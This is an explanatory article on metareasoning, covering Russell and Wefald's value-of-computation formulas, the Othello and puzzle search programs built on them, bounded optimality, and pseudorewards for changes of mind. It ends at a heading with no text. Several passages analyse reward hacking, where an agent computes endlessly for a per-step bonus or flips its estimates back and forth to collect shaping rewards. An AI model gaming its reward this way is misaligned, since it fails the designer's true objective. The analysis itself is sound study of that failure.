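# Rewarding an Agent for Useful Thinking: Metareasoning, Changes of Mind, and When Internal Rewards Match the True Objective

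## Background: choosing what to think about, and learning from reward

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform. An agent, such as a chess program or a person weighing two job offers, must decide how long to think before acting, and about what, because thinking takes time and most possible thoughts would not change the choice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked since the late 1980s on treating this decision with the same mathematics as decisions about actions. An agent might also learn to think well if its designer rewarded it for helpful thoughts. These internal rewards can train the wrong behaviour if their sum differs from the result the designer wants.

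### Thinking as a choice

Chess computers examine far more possibilities than human players do. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) write that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, evaluated 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says that a program can look ahead along billions of lines of play, while a human player, as far as anyone can tell, follows a few dozen at most.

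Which few dozen? A good player does not spend time on what would follow from a stupid reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make it. Nor is there any use in studying a move that is already plainly terrible, since more study will only confirm the verdict. In *Stuart Russell*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell gives a less obvious case. One move leads to a certain draw. Another looks somewhat worse and probably loses, but there is a chance that it wins. The second move is the one to think about, although it is the less promising of the two, because only there could thinking change the player's mind and so lead to a better move on the board. (The formal version of this idea, that a computation is worth something only if it can change the choice, took shape between 1966 and 1991.)

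Human players seem to ration their thinking in roughly this way. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deep search improves on the move a shallow search would pick, and compared this with how long the player took. Players thought longer where the deep search helped more, and the relationship was tighter among stronger players. The evidence is limited because Stockfish does not search as people do, though the number of games averages out many of its quirks, and because a clock records only how long a player thought, not what about. Russek and colleagues do not assume that players consciously weigh the benefits of further thought against its drawbacks, only that their habits lead to about the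 same choices as such weighing would.

At the object level, an agent chooses an action in the world, such as a chess move. At the metalevel, it chooses what to compute and when to stop. Callaway and colleagues express these choices as the questions "what should I do?" and "how should I decide what to do?" (The manifesto *Metareasoning* instead uses "object level" for the reasoning itself and "ground level" for the action beneath it.) In the thesis *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay asks both parts of the metalevel question, which computations will best inform the decision and how long the agent should think before it acts.

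Confusing the levels has practical consequences. Some game programs choose which moves to simulate with rules from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play. The gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, whereas a program that simulates a bad move loses only the time the simulation took. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that a program using the gambler's rules tends to avoid simulating moves with low current estimates, even when further simulation might overturn those estimates, and has no rule for when to stop thinking and play.

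The example from here on is an agent that must choose between two actions, A and B. It currently estimates the value of A at 0.6 and the value of B at 0.5, and each computation reduces its reward by 0.01. The values can be read as chances of success, so an action certain to succeed is worth 1. A is the agent's preferred action, meaning the one it would take if it stopped thinking now.

### Learning from reward

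Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent has to work out from the rewards alone which actions are right. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as one game, rather than at any single step.

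The sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode is the return. Many problems weight later rewards less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 discounted over ten steps adds only about 0.35 to the return; with γ at 1, every reward counts in full, however late it arrives. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) write that values turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. For example, a chess player who judges positions well can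 recognize a blunder before the game is over.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a formal model made up of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The designer has a lot of freedom in choosing what counts as a state or an action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives examples ranging from setting the temperature of a vat of bacteria to deciding whether to go to graduate school, and notes that "some actions might be totally mental or computational".

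### Deliberation as a decision process

Hay and colleagues take up that possibility and describe deliberation as its own MDP. Each state, called a belief state, consists of the results of the agent's computations so far and the estimated value of every action, which those results determine. In each belief state, the agent can either perform another computation or stop and act. A computation gives a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and moves the agent to a new belief state. The agent cannot predict that state with certainty because it does not yet know the computation's result. Stopping ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the estimated value of the preferred action. There is no discounting (γ = 1), since c already accounts for the agent's time.

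Hay and colleagues show that if the computations are simulated trials that either succeed or fail, and the agent begins with no idea of any action's chance of success, then an action that has succeeded in s out of n trials has an estimated value of (s + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that has simulated A three times, with two successes, and has never simulated B has the estimates from the running example, 3/5 for A and 1/2 for B. If it now simulates B once, the estimate for B moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. The preferred action switches to B if the estimate rises to 2/3 and remains A if it falls to 1/3.

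Write m(b) for the estimated value of the preferred action in belief state b. If the agent performs N computations and ends in belief state b_N, its return is

m(b_N) − cN

or, in words, the quality of the final decision minus the cost of the thinking that led to it. The average of this quantity is the true objective, the thing the designer wants the agent to maximise. In the running example an agent that acts at once gets 0.6, and one that performs five fruitless computations and then takes A gets 0.55.

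When the agent stops thinking and acts, its final reward is its own *estimate* of the action's value, whereas the designer presumably cares about the actual outcome. Callaway and colleagues point out that the two agree on average if the agent's model is unbiased, and that the estimate is then less noisy. If the agent overrates B, the two no longer agree. It could reason its way to an estimate of 0.9 and receive a reward of 0.9 in training for an action that succeeds half the time.

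What would an ideal agent do in this process? In every belief state it compares stopping with continuing. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives the comparison for any procedure that spends an internal resource and counts only through its final output. Put in terms of rewards rather than his losses, it reads:

V*(b) = max { m(b), max over computations of ( −c + E[V*(b′)] ) }

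Here V*(b) is the best return the agent can expect from belief state b, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and E is the average over its possible results. The agent should keep thinking exactly when some computation makes the second term larger than the first. If computation is limited by a fixed budget instead of a penalty, the same comparison holds once the state includes the remaining budget. Tuisov also notes that this description fits only thinking that doesn't change the world. An agent that deliberates while its opponent's clock runs, or that learns about a drug by giving it to patients, faces a different problem. A simulated win earns no object-level reward, even if the rule that steers the simulations counts it as a reward.

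Hay and colleagues prove that the ideal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the gain from learning every action's true value, divided by c. In the running example no action is worth more than 1, so perfect knowledge could add at most 0.4 to the 0.6 the agent already expects, and the ideal agent performs at most 40 computations on average. It may perform more in a single episode. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent doesn't know which. If c is small enough, the best policy keeps simulating the second action as long as its successes and failures differ by no more than one. Alternating successes and failures can keep the agent computing for any length of time, although long runs become exponentially rare. The total charge for computation in one episode can therefore exceed what the decision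 is worth, even though the agent's policy is optimal.

The description is now used well beyond game-playing programs. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, restates it and adds that some reasoners cannot observe their own processing directly. A planner can see the whole tree of moves it has built so far, but a system that controls attention, for example, has to infer the contents of working memory. Its state must therefore record what it believes about its own processing.

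The comparison between stopping and continuing is much easier to write down than to solve. Tuisov concedes that solving it is in general as hard as the search problem the agent set out to shorten, so the agent could spend more time deciding how to think than it saves. Instead, the agent can learn a metalevel policy by reinforcement learning, so that choosing the next computation becomes quick. Callaway and colleagues argue that people do something similar.

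### The credit problem

An agent learning to think in this way has trouble telling which computations were useful. The only immediate reward for a computation is a penalty for performing it. Any benefit comes at the end of the episode, as a single reward for the final action, which doesn't show which computations earned it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the general problem in 1961, in words that Pignatelli and colleagues quote: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The learner has to work out how to divide the credit among those decisions.

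In the running example, suppose the agent looks further ahead along various lines of play. It performs ten computations, each of which lowers its return by 0.01. Only the seventh changes an estimate, raising B's from 0.5 to 0.7. After the tenth, the agent takes B and gets a return of 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60, the same as if it had taken A without thinking. Judged by this return, the deliberation as a whole was worthless, even though the seventh computation improved the decision by 0.1 and lowered the return by only 0.01.

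Counting the return from each computation onwards does not pick out the seventh either. The return is 0.66 from the seventh and 0.69 from the tenth, which found nothing, because each computation reduces the return and fewer remain. An accurate value function would reveal the difference, since the value of the agent's belief state jumps only at the seventh computation. But the learner has to build its value function from the same final rewards. Over enough episodes, useful computations will appear more often before good outcomes than before bad ones, and the learner can pick them out. With hundreds of computations per episode, this takes a great many episodes. Until then, the most reliable pattern in the data is that thinking reduces the return, so a learner that has not yet found a useful computation may well learn not to think at all.

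This difficulty is common to problems with rare or late rewards, and it remains open. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a paper on long-horizon control of machines, starts from the fact that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome, so the learner can hardly tell useful behaviour from coincidence.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent along the way. A pseudoreward is a reward that the agent receives during learning but that is not part of the true objective, and reward shaping means adding pseudorewards to speed up learning. For deliberation, the natural candidate is a pseudoreward given whenever a computation improves the decision. In the episode above, the agent would receive the 0.1 immediately after the seventh computation.

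The agent learns to maximise whatever reward it receives. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because the program might find ways to capture pieces even if it loses the game. Rewarding an agent for thinking can fail in the same way. Suppose a designer, worried that the agent never thinks, gives it a bonus of 0.02 for every computation. Each computation carries a penalty of 0.01, so the agent now gains 0.01 each time it computes. Its best policy in training is to compute for ever and never act, and its score on the true objective falls by 0.01 with every step. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high training reward while doing badly on the true objective. The bonus fails because the agent can increase its total bonus over the episode at will without making better decisions.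 A theorem from 1999 gives a condition on pseudorewards under which that cannot happen.

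## 1966 to 1991: a computation is worth something only if it can change the choice

A designer who wants to reward useful computations must first measure how useful each one is. Russell's measure came from a question decision analysts asked in the 1960s about how much someone should pay for information before making a choice.

### From information to computation

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020), a paper on planning by simulating possible futures, credits Ronald Howard of Stanford University with being the first to calculate the economic gain from a piece of information, in 1966. The value of information is the decision-maker's expected payoff when choosing with the information, minus their expected payoff when choosing without it.

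Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, which have estimated values of 0.6 and 0.5. B is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, with equal probability, and an informant who knows which offers to sell the answer. If B will succeed, the agent switches to B and gets 1 instead of 0.6. If B will fail, the agent takes A, as it would have done anyway. The answer is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the agent should pay no more than that. If A were certain to succeed, the answer would be worth nothing, however uncertain B was.

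Howard's information comes from outside, for example from a market survey or a medical test, whereas a computation gives the agent no new facts about the world. A chess player who looks five moves ahead learns only what the rules and the position already implied. The computation reduces what Sezener and Dayan call computational uncertainty, in which the agent doesn't know the value of a move because it hasn't yet performed the necessary computations. In 1968 James Matheson showed that Howard's reasoning also applies to computations. He combined a model of the decision with a model of the results that the computations might give, so that whether to compute became a decision problem itself.

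This implies a standard of rationality that the British statistician I. J. Good called Type II. An agent with Type I rationality chooses the action with the highest expected value, ignoring the time and effort spent thinking. Type II rationality takes them into account. A shopper who spends an hour comparing prices to save a few pence may be rational in the Type I sense but not in the Type II sense.

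With Type II rationality, deciding how to think can take more computation than it saves. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that a little metareasoning can still do better than either perfect metareasoning or none. He compares it with training a neural network. Random changes to the network take little computation but achieve little, and calculating the best possible change at each step takes too much, so rough improvements that are quick to compute often work best. Russell's answer, which he describes in his interview, was to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. Under this standard, called bounded optimality, the best program for a given machine is the one that does best on average in the environments it will face. A program can meet that standard without proving that each of its thoughts was the right one.

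In the 1980s several researchers tried to build this idea into working systems. *Decision-Theoretic Control of Problem Solving* (1988) measured the benefit of a piece of reasoning by the value of the information in its output. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, described part of their work on Protos, a program that reasons about high-stakes medical decisions and chooses when to stop reasoning and act. Their central quantity, the expected value of computation, is the average quality of the decision after a computation, minus the decision's current quality and the cost of the computation.

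Protos controls how precisely it calculates probabilities. Suppose treating a patient is better than waiting whenever the probability of a disease is above 0.3. If a rough calculation has placed the probability between 0.5 and 0.8, a finer one cannot change the treatment and only delays it. If the rough calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 0.5, more precision may be worth the delay.

### Two ways to change the choice

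Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991; first version 1989) and in the book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Liu's (1999) summary of part of the book, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, gives the basic definition. The benefit of a computation is the value of the action the agent prefers afterwards minus the value of the action it preferred before. The value of the computation is this benefit minus the loss caused by the time it takes.

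The agent has only estimates of these values, so it has to work out the benefit from how the computation might change its estimates. Let α be the current estimate for the preferred action and β the estimate for the best alternative. In the running example, α is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

Suppose first that the computation is about a rival, such as B. Let x be the rival's estimate after the computation, and let p(x) be the probability density of x, which describes how likely each result is in the agent's view. If x turns out below α, the agent keeps its preferred action and has gained nothing. If x is above α, it switches and gains x − α. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a 1990 paper that went online in 2013, writes the average gain as

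benefit = ∫ from α to ∞ of (x − α) p(x) dx

The integral adds up the gain from every result that would make the agent switch, weighted by that result's probability. It leaves out results below α.

Now suppose that the computation is about the preferred action itself. Let x be its new estimate and q(x) the density of x. If x stays above β, nothing changes. If x falls below β, the agent switches to the rival and gets β where it would otherwise have got x:

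benefit = ∫ from −∞ to β of (β − x) q(x) dx

A computation can improve a decision even when it lowers the reward the agent expects. If one lowers the estimated value of A from 0.6 to 0.3, the agent switches to B and expects 0.5, less than it expected before. But without the computation it would have taken A, which now looks to be worth only 0.3, so the computation has improved the decision by 0.2.

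Sezener and Dayan cover both integrals with one definition, the average of the highest estimate after the computation minus the highest estimate now. This definition and the integrals agree on average as long as the agent's estimates are unbiased. Suppose a computation moves A to 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability. The integral for the preferred action gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The highest estimate is 0.6 now and becomes 0.5 or 0.9, an average of 0.7, so it also rises by 0.1. The two can differ in a single episode, as they do here when A falls.

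When a computation has only a few possible results, the integral becomes a sum. For example, a computation might move B to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Only the rise to 0.7 makes the agent switch, so the benefit is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.05. After the cost of 0.01, the computation is worth 0.04 and the agent should perform it. If the result were instead uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7, only a quarter of the possible results would exceed 0.6, by an average of 0.05. The benefit would then be 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, barely more than the cost.

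Reducing uncertainty has no value unless it can change the agent's choice. If a computation will move B to 0.45 or 0.55, the agent will take A either way, so the benefit is zero and the agent loses 0.01 by performing it. This is true even if the computation would settle the value of B permanently. A computation that moves A to 0.55 or 0.65 is equally useless, because A stays ahead of B in both cases.

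The gap between the actions' values matters as much as the uncertainty. If α were 0.69 instead of 0.6, the computation that moves B to 0.3 or 0.7 would bring a benefit of only 0.005, and the agent would do better to act at once.

### Why looking one computation ahead fails

Russell and Wefald needed several simplifications to get a formula that a program could use, and Liu lists the main ones. The utility lost to a computation depends only on how long it takes, not on the action the agent finally chooses. The agent compares single computations, not sequences of them. It evaluates each one as though it had to act immediately afterwards, which Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption. Later writers call this kind of evaluation myopic.

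Suppose each computation moves B up or down by 0.09 with equal probability. One computation takes B from 0.5 to 0.59 or 0.41. Both are below 0.6, so the formula gives a benefit of zero, and an agent that relies on it takes A without thinking.

A better plan is to compute once, stop if B falls, and compute again if B rises. If B rises to 0.59, the second computation takes it to 0.68 or back to 0.50. The agent reaches 0.68 a quarter of the time and then gains 0.08 by switching, for an average benefit of 0.02. It always does the first computation and does the second half the time, so computing subtracts 0.015 on average. The plan is therefore worth 0.005 more than acting at once. An agent that always did both computations would lose 0.02 to computing and only break even. The plan works because the agent sees the first result before deciding whether to do the second computation.

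With B at 0.59, the one-step formula gives the second computation a benefit of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, four times the cost, so the agent would run it. But the agent never reaches that point, because the formula doesn't count making the second computation worthwhile as a benefit of the first.

The one-step formula can underestimate a computation's value but not overestimate it, provided the probabilities are right, because the agent can always stop straight after the computation. When the one-step value is positive, thinking is better than acting, so the formula can make an agent stop too early but not too late. It can also make the agent choose the wrong computation when several are available.

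Sezener and Dayan use an example to show how much the later computations can matter. One room contains two closed boxes and another contains five, and each box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution. A person must choose a room and then keep the contents of one box in it. The rooms are equally good if the person must choose a box without looking inside, but the room with five is better if they can look inside all the boxes after entering. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, the best of two boxes holds about 67 dollars on average and the best of five about 83. Sezener and Dayan use this contrast to define two estimates for every action. The static value assumes no further computation before the agent acts, and the dynamic value assumes that the agent will resolve all its remaining uncertainty. The expected value of an action after any particular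 number of computations lies between them.

An agent may also lack the time to finish a line of thought. Sezener gives the example of a chess player, short of time, who ignores a complicated move because she doubts she could think through its consequences. Starting to analyze that move would make sense if she had ten minutes left, but not if she had ten seconds.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) derives the formula under the single-step assumption and also shows that the assumption is untenable in general. Russell and Wefald used it anyway because evaluating sequences of computations takes so much more work. With 20 computations to choose from at each step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five, even before the agent considers how its choices should depend on earlier results.

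### Search programs built on the formula

In a game such as Othello or chess, a computation evaluates one more position in the tree of possible moves and replies. Its result can affect the choice of move only if it changes the value at every step back up the tree. At the opponent's turn, the program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move B, which the program values at 0.5 and 0.8, so B is worth 0.5. Further search below the reply worth 0.8 cannot raise B's value, because the opponent could still choose the other reply. Search below the reply worth 0.5 could raise B's value, but only to 0.8, because beyond that the opponent would switch replies.

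If the better reply were worth 0.55 instead of 0.8, searching below the other reply could not raise B above 0.55, so the program would still prefer move A, at 0.6. Russell calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value can change which move currently looks best. The program can skip such positions without calculating any integral.

Alpha-beta search, a standard method for game programs, also skips positions that cannot affect the result, but otherwise examines every line of play to a fixed depth. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS\*, has no fixed depth. It repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then plays its preferred move. At Othello it soundly beat an alpha-beta program that scored positions by the same rule, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

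Each computation in MGSS\* examined all the possible replies to a position at once, which is wasteful when the first reply already shows that a move is bad. Russell's 1990 paper introduced a successor, MGSS2, that examines one reply at a time. The program must then estimate a position's value after examining only some of the opponent's replies. The value of the worst reply so far is too optimistic, because an unexamined reply may be worse. If each of n unexamined replies has a probability Q of being worse than a given value, the probability that at least one is worse is 1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ. With four unexamined replies and a Q of 0.1, that is 0.34. MGSS2 uses this distribution to lower its estimate by the right amount on average and to decide whether another reply is worth examining.

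Russell tested MGSS2 at Othello against alpha-beta searches of depths 2 and 6. The games started from random positions, and both programs used the same scoring rule. He set the cost of time for MGSS2 so that it would play at least as well as its opponent. The nodes in the table are the positions in each program's search tree.

| Opponent | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes |
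|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 used about a fifth as many nodes as the shallow search and about a sixtieth as many as the deep one. Russell called the results preliminary, and the numbers of games are small. A player no better than its opponent would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. But the main claim is that MGSS2 played about as well with far fewer nodes, and a few lucky games can't explain a factor of 60. The node counts are a more doubtful measure of total effort, because they leave out the work of deciding which node to examine next. Russell concedes that the full formula "is not that easy to evaluate on the fly", and MGSS2 relies on approximations and tables calculated in advance.

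In puzzles and route-finding, which have no opponent, a computation's value comes from the integral for the preferred action. Russell and Wefald's program for these problems is DTA\*. Prasangsit's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), a summary of the book's fifth chapter, explains how it chooses what to examine. The program estimates the cost of reaching the goal by each possible move, using a rule that never overestimates. Looking further ahead can raise such an estimate but not lower it. If one route appears to take 10 minutes and another 12, more search along the 12-minute route is pointless, since it can only make that route look worse. The program's choice can change only if it finds that the 10-minute route takes more than 12.

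The estimate for a route is the time of the fastest continuation found so far, so the program would switch only if the estimate for every continuation under 12 minutes rose above 12. DTA\* therefore starts with the continuation whose estimate is least likely to rise that far. If the search will change the choice, the program has to examine all of those continuations anyway, and the order makes little difference. If it won't, this order lets the program find that out soonest, then stop and move.

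Russell and Wefald compared DTA\* with a method that searches to a preset depth, on the sliding-tile 15-puzzle and on path planning for a robot. Later, *Heuristic Search When Time Matters* included DTA\* in a wider comparison of methods that trade search time against solution quality. The researchers believed they were the first to evaluate many of these ideas thoroughly, so DTA\* went a long time without a broad independent test.

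Russell also hoped the approach would spare programmers from inventing a new algorithm for every kind of game. In the interview he says that the methods for two-player games fail once a game has a third player, or dice, as in backgammon, whereas people learn new games without anyone redesigning how they think. His 1990 paper suggests that its formulas would apply to backgammon with slight changes, and that the savings should be larger there and in Go, because those games have many more possibilities at each turn. The paper reports experiments only for Othello.

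The formula also needs the densities p(x) and q(x). For MGSS\*, Russell and Wefald estimated them from Othello statistics on how much a position's value tends to change when a program looks one move further. A program for another game would need its own statistics, unless it could learn from experience which computations tend to be useful.

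## 1991 to 2016: Russell's proposal to reward the thoughts that improve a decision

The 1991 formula depends on statistics that someone has to gather separately for each game. Russell and Wefald also worked on programs that learn this kind of information for themselves. *Adaptive Learning of Decision-Theoretic Search Control Knowledge* (Wefald and Russell, 1989) is on this problem and dates from the same year as their paper on the Othello program.

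On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell says that the Othello program's metareasoning came partly from learning. He could play it the next day and feel that it had become a lot smarter and more aggressive, punishing every small mistake. His impression doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing computations better. He adds that his group's methods were also much more efficient than alpha-beta search at backgammon, which his 1990 paper had mentioned only as a possibility.

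### Learning a computation's value from its results

A program can learn the probabilities and put them into the formula, or it can learn directly how much each kind of computation tends to help. In 1997 Russell suggested that reinforcement learning could suit the metalevel because the improvement in decision quality can be measured afterward.

Before a computation, the agent has to average over every possible result to estimate the improvement. Afterwards, it can calculate the improvement from the one result it got. If the computation moves B to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability while A stays at 0.6, the agent records an improvement of 0 when B falls and 0.1 when B rises. Over 100 such computations, the average will be about 0.05, give or take 0.005. The formula gives the same 0.05, but the agent learned it without knowing the probabilities.

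The learner needs a way to group similar computations, because the same chess position rarely comes up twice. It might group them by the gap between the two best estimates and by how much such computations have changed an estimate before. If the groups are too coarse, each group's average mixes useful computations with useless ones.

Learning can also avoid the single-step assumption, which made the formula ignore computations that are useful only when another follows. In the earlier example, where each computation moves B up or down by 0.09, the recorded improvement of the first one is always 0. But a learner that adds up improvements and costs over the whole episode learns that continuing from 0.59 is worth 0.03 on average. It then credits the first computation with an even chance of reaching 0.59. Half of 0.03, minus the first computation's cost of 0.01, is 0.005, the true value of the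 two-step plan.

Russell gives a more recent example of learning to reason in an interview with Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*. He says a system can learn from experience by "discovering which reasoning steps turn out to be useful for solving a problem", and his example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. In his account, it learns to evaluate positions and to control its own deliberations, so it finds good moves with less computation. On the podcast he says that AlphaGo can look 40 to 60 moves ahead, where an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. It tries many moves early in a search, then drops the terrible ones and follows a few lines very deeply.

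Russell also says in the podcast that the real reason to think is that "there's some possibility of changing your mind about what to do", and that the change of mind should result in a better final action. Together with his remarks on learning, this suggests rewarding any computation that changes the preferred action for the better. But he doesn't say in these remarks how large the reward should be or how to measure "better", and the reward can train a good or bad thinker depending on those details.

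### The best program for the machine

A designer can use Russell's standard of bounded optimality to tell whether such a reward worked. The standard measures how well the finished program performs on a particular machine in a particular class of environments, such as chess games against club players.

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell points out that only a finite number of programs can run on a given machine, so one of them, or a small group of equally good ones, must be best. But that number can be very large. His first program ran on a Sinclair programmable calculator that held about 21 steps. If each step could be any of 20 instructions, there would be about 2 × 10²⁷ possible programs. He therefore recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can find the best program.

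Which program is best depends on the machine, because a program has to act before the world changes. As a schoolboy, Russell took his chess program to Imperial College as a box of punched cards. He got eight seconds of computer time, and reading and compiling the cards took about five, which left three seconds to choose one move. More chess knowledge would have meant more cards and less time to search, so the best program for that machine was probably not the one with the most chess knowledge. If the program had been twice as long and had taken twice as long to read, it would never have made a move.

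Under this standard, an agent's score depends on how well it acts after training and how much time it takes, including the time it spends choosing its computations. The rewards it collects in training don't count. If a learned rule takes as long to pick a computation as the computation takes to run, the program gets through half as many computations in its three seconds, so it must choose them well enough to make up for the loss.

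The right cost of time also depends on the environment. If each computation costs 0.01, an agent learns to perform one that brings a benefit of 0.05. In a faster game, where the same computation costs 0.06, it would do better to act at once. An agent can therefore learn to maximize its reward and still fall short of bounded optimality if the designer set the cost of time for a different game.

Russell proposed bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence in 1997 and again in a 2016 update. He argued that it is closer to the informal idea of intelligence than the usual notion of a rational agent, and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice. The main practical objection is that the definition specifies which program is best but not how to find it. Learning is one answer, since it gradually improves one program instead of searching through all possible programs.

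Daishi Harada and Russell worked on this for search programs. Their extended abstract, *Learning Search Strategies*, appears in the AAAI symposium papers *Search Techniques for Problem Solving Under Uncertainty and Incomplete Information* (1999).

A search program repeatedly decides which position in the tree to examine next and whether to stop and commit to a move, based on the values its search has passed back up the tree so far. These choices form the same metalevel decision process, with the partly built tree as the belief state. If the designer formulates it carefully, for instance by counting the time the program spends deciding, a solution is also a bounded optimal controller. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to look for that solution because the program can practise on as many searches as needed.

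A program cannot learn a separate value for every possible search tree because there are too many of them. In a game with 30 possible moves at every turn, the first step of a search produces 30 positions. Each later step examines one position and replaces it with 30 more. There are 30 choices for the second step, 59 for the third, 88 for the fourth and 117 for the fifth, so there are about 18 million ways to carry out the first five steps. The program also gets no reward for a good choice until it makes a move. These two problems make it appealing to reward the program during the search.

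### Three ways to reward a change of mind

The simplest scheme is a fixed bonus, in which the agent receives the same reward every time its preferred action changes. A designer could instead reward the estimated gain, which is the value of the new preferred action minus the value of the old one, both as the agent estimates them after the computation. The real gain is the same difference, based on how well the two actions actually do.

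*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) uses the estimated gain in models of how people learn to plan a route. Its equation for the pseudoreward can be written as

PR = E[R of the new plan | b′] − E[R of the old plan | b′]

Here R is the total reward along a route, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and E is the average given those beliefs. If a route that seemed worth 8 turns out to be worth 2, and the next best is worth 5, the planner receives 5 − 2 = 3 for discovering the problem. The planner gets this added reward because external rewards for planning well are so few. The researchers hypothesize that the brain might generate rewards of its own to speed up the learning.

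On average, the estimated gain from a computation equals the benefit in the 1991 formula, provided the agent's probabilities are right. The fixed bonus doesn't depend on that benefit. Suppose the agent receives 0.05 each time it changes its choice, on top of the reward for its final action, and can perform only one of two computations. The first moves B to 0.39 or 0.61 with equal probability. It changes the choice half the time, but each change is an improvement of only 0.01, so its benefit of 0.005 is less than its cost. The second moves B to 0.8 one time in ten, and otherwise to about 0.47. Its benefit is 0.02, twice its cost. With the bonus, the first earns the agent 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.030 on average and the second 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025. The agent learns to prefer the computation that isn't worth doing, because it changes the choice more often.

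The table shows what the agent receives under each scheme. A's true value is 0.6, the agent initially estimates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the fixed bonus is 0.05.

| What the agent finds | Fixed bonus | Estimated gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rises to 0.7, and is really worth 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B rises to 0.61, and is really worth 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B rises to 0.9, but is really worth 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
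| A falls to 0.4 and then returns to 0.6; B is really worth 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

When B rises to 0.9, the agent's thinking leads it to choose a worse action, and it receives its largest reward for that thinking. If some computations regularly make actions look better than they are, an agent trained on the estimated gain will learn to seek out those computations.

The last case can happen even if the agent ends up with accurate estimates. It changes its mind twice and returns to its original choice, but it is rewarded for an estimated gain both times. A program that searches one move deeper at a time could learn to do this repeatedly. When its search ends with its own move, before the opponent's reply, it estimates A's value at 0.6. When its search ends with the opponent's reply, the estimate is 0.4. Every two further steps then bring 0.20 in rewards, minus 0.02 for computation, and leave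 the choice unchanged. In training, the program would earn the most reward by searching for as long as it could.

Unbiased estimates would prevent this habit, because the agent could not predict which way an estimate would move next. It would still sometimes change its mind and change it back, but those episodes would be balanced by others in which A rose and the agent received no reward because its choice stayed the same. Whether the estimated gain is safe therefore depends partly on how good the agent's estimates are, and they are likely to be poor early in training.

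Even accurate gains can mislead the agent if the designer adds them to the reward for the final action, because the agent then counts each improvement twice. For example, a computation with a benefit of 0.008 and a penalty of 0.01 isn't worth performing, but the agent performs it because double counting raises the benefit to 0.016. The designer can avoid this by replacing the final reward with the gains, but only if the gains add up to the improvement in the final decision.

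The real gain avoids the problems in the last two rows, since a change for the worse reduces the agent's reward and a change back restores it. However, the designer has to know how both actions would turn out, and an agent in the world takes only one. In chess, a much deeper search can approximate the truth, much as Russek and colleagues used Stockfish to judge the moves that a shallow search would pick. Where the designer can only try the actions and see whether they succeed, the measurement is noisy. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 70%, it takes about 400 trials of each to measure the difference of 0.1 to within about 0.03. For most decisions outside games and simulators, nobody can find out how the rejected action would have gone.

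## 1998 to 1999: internal rewards that trained the wrong behaviour, and the condition that prevents it

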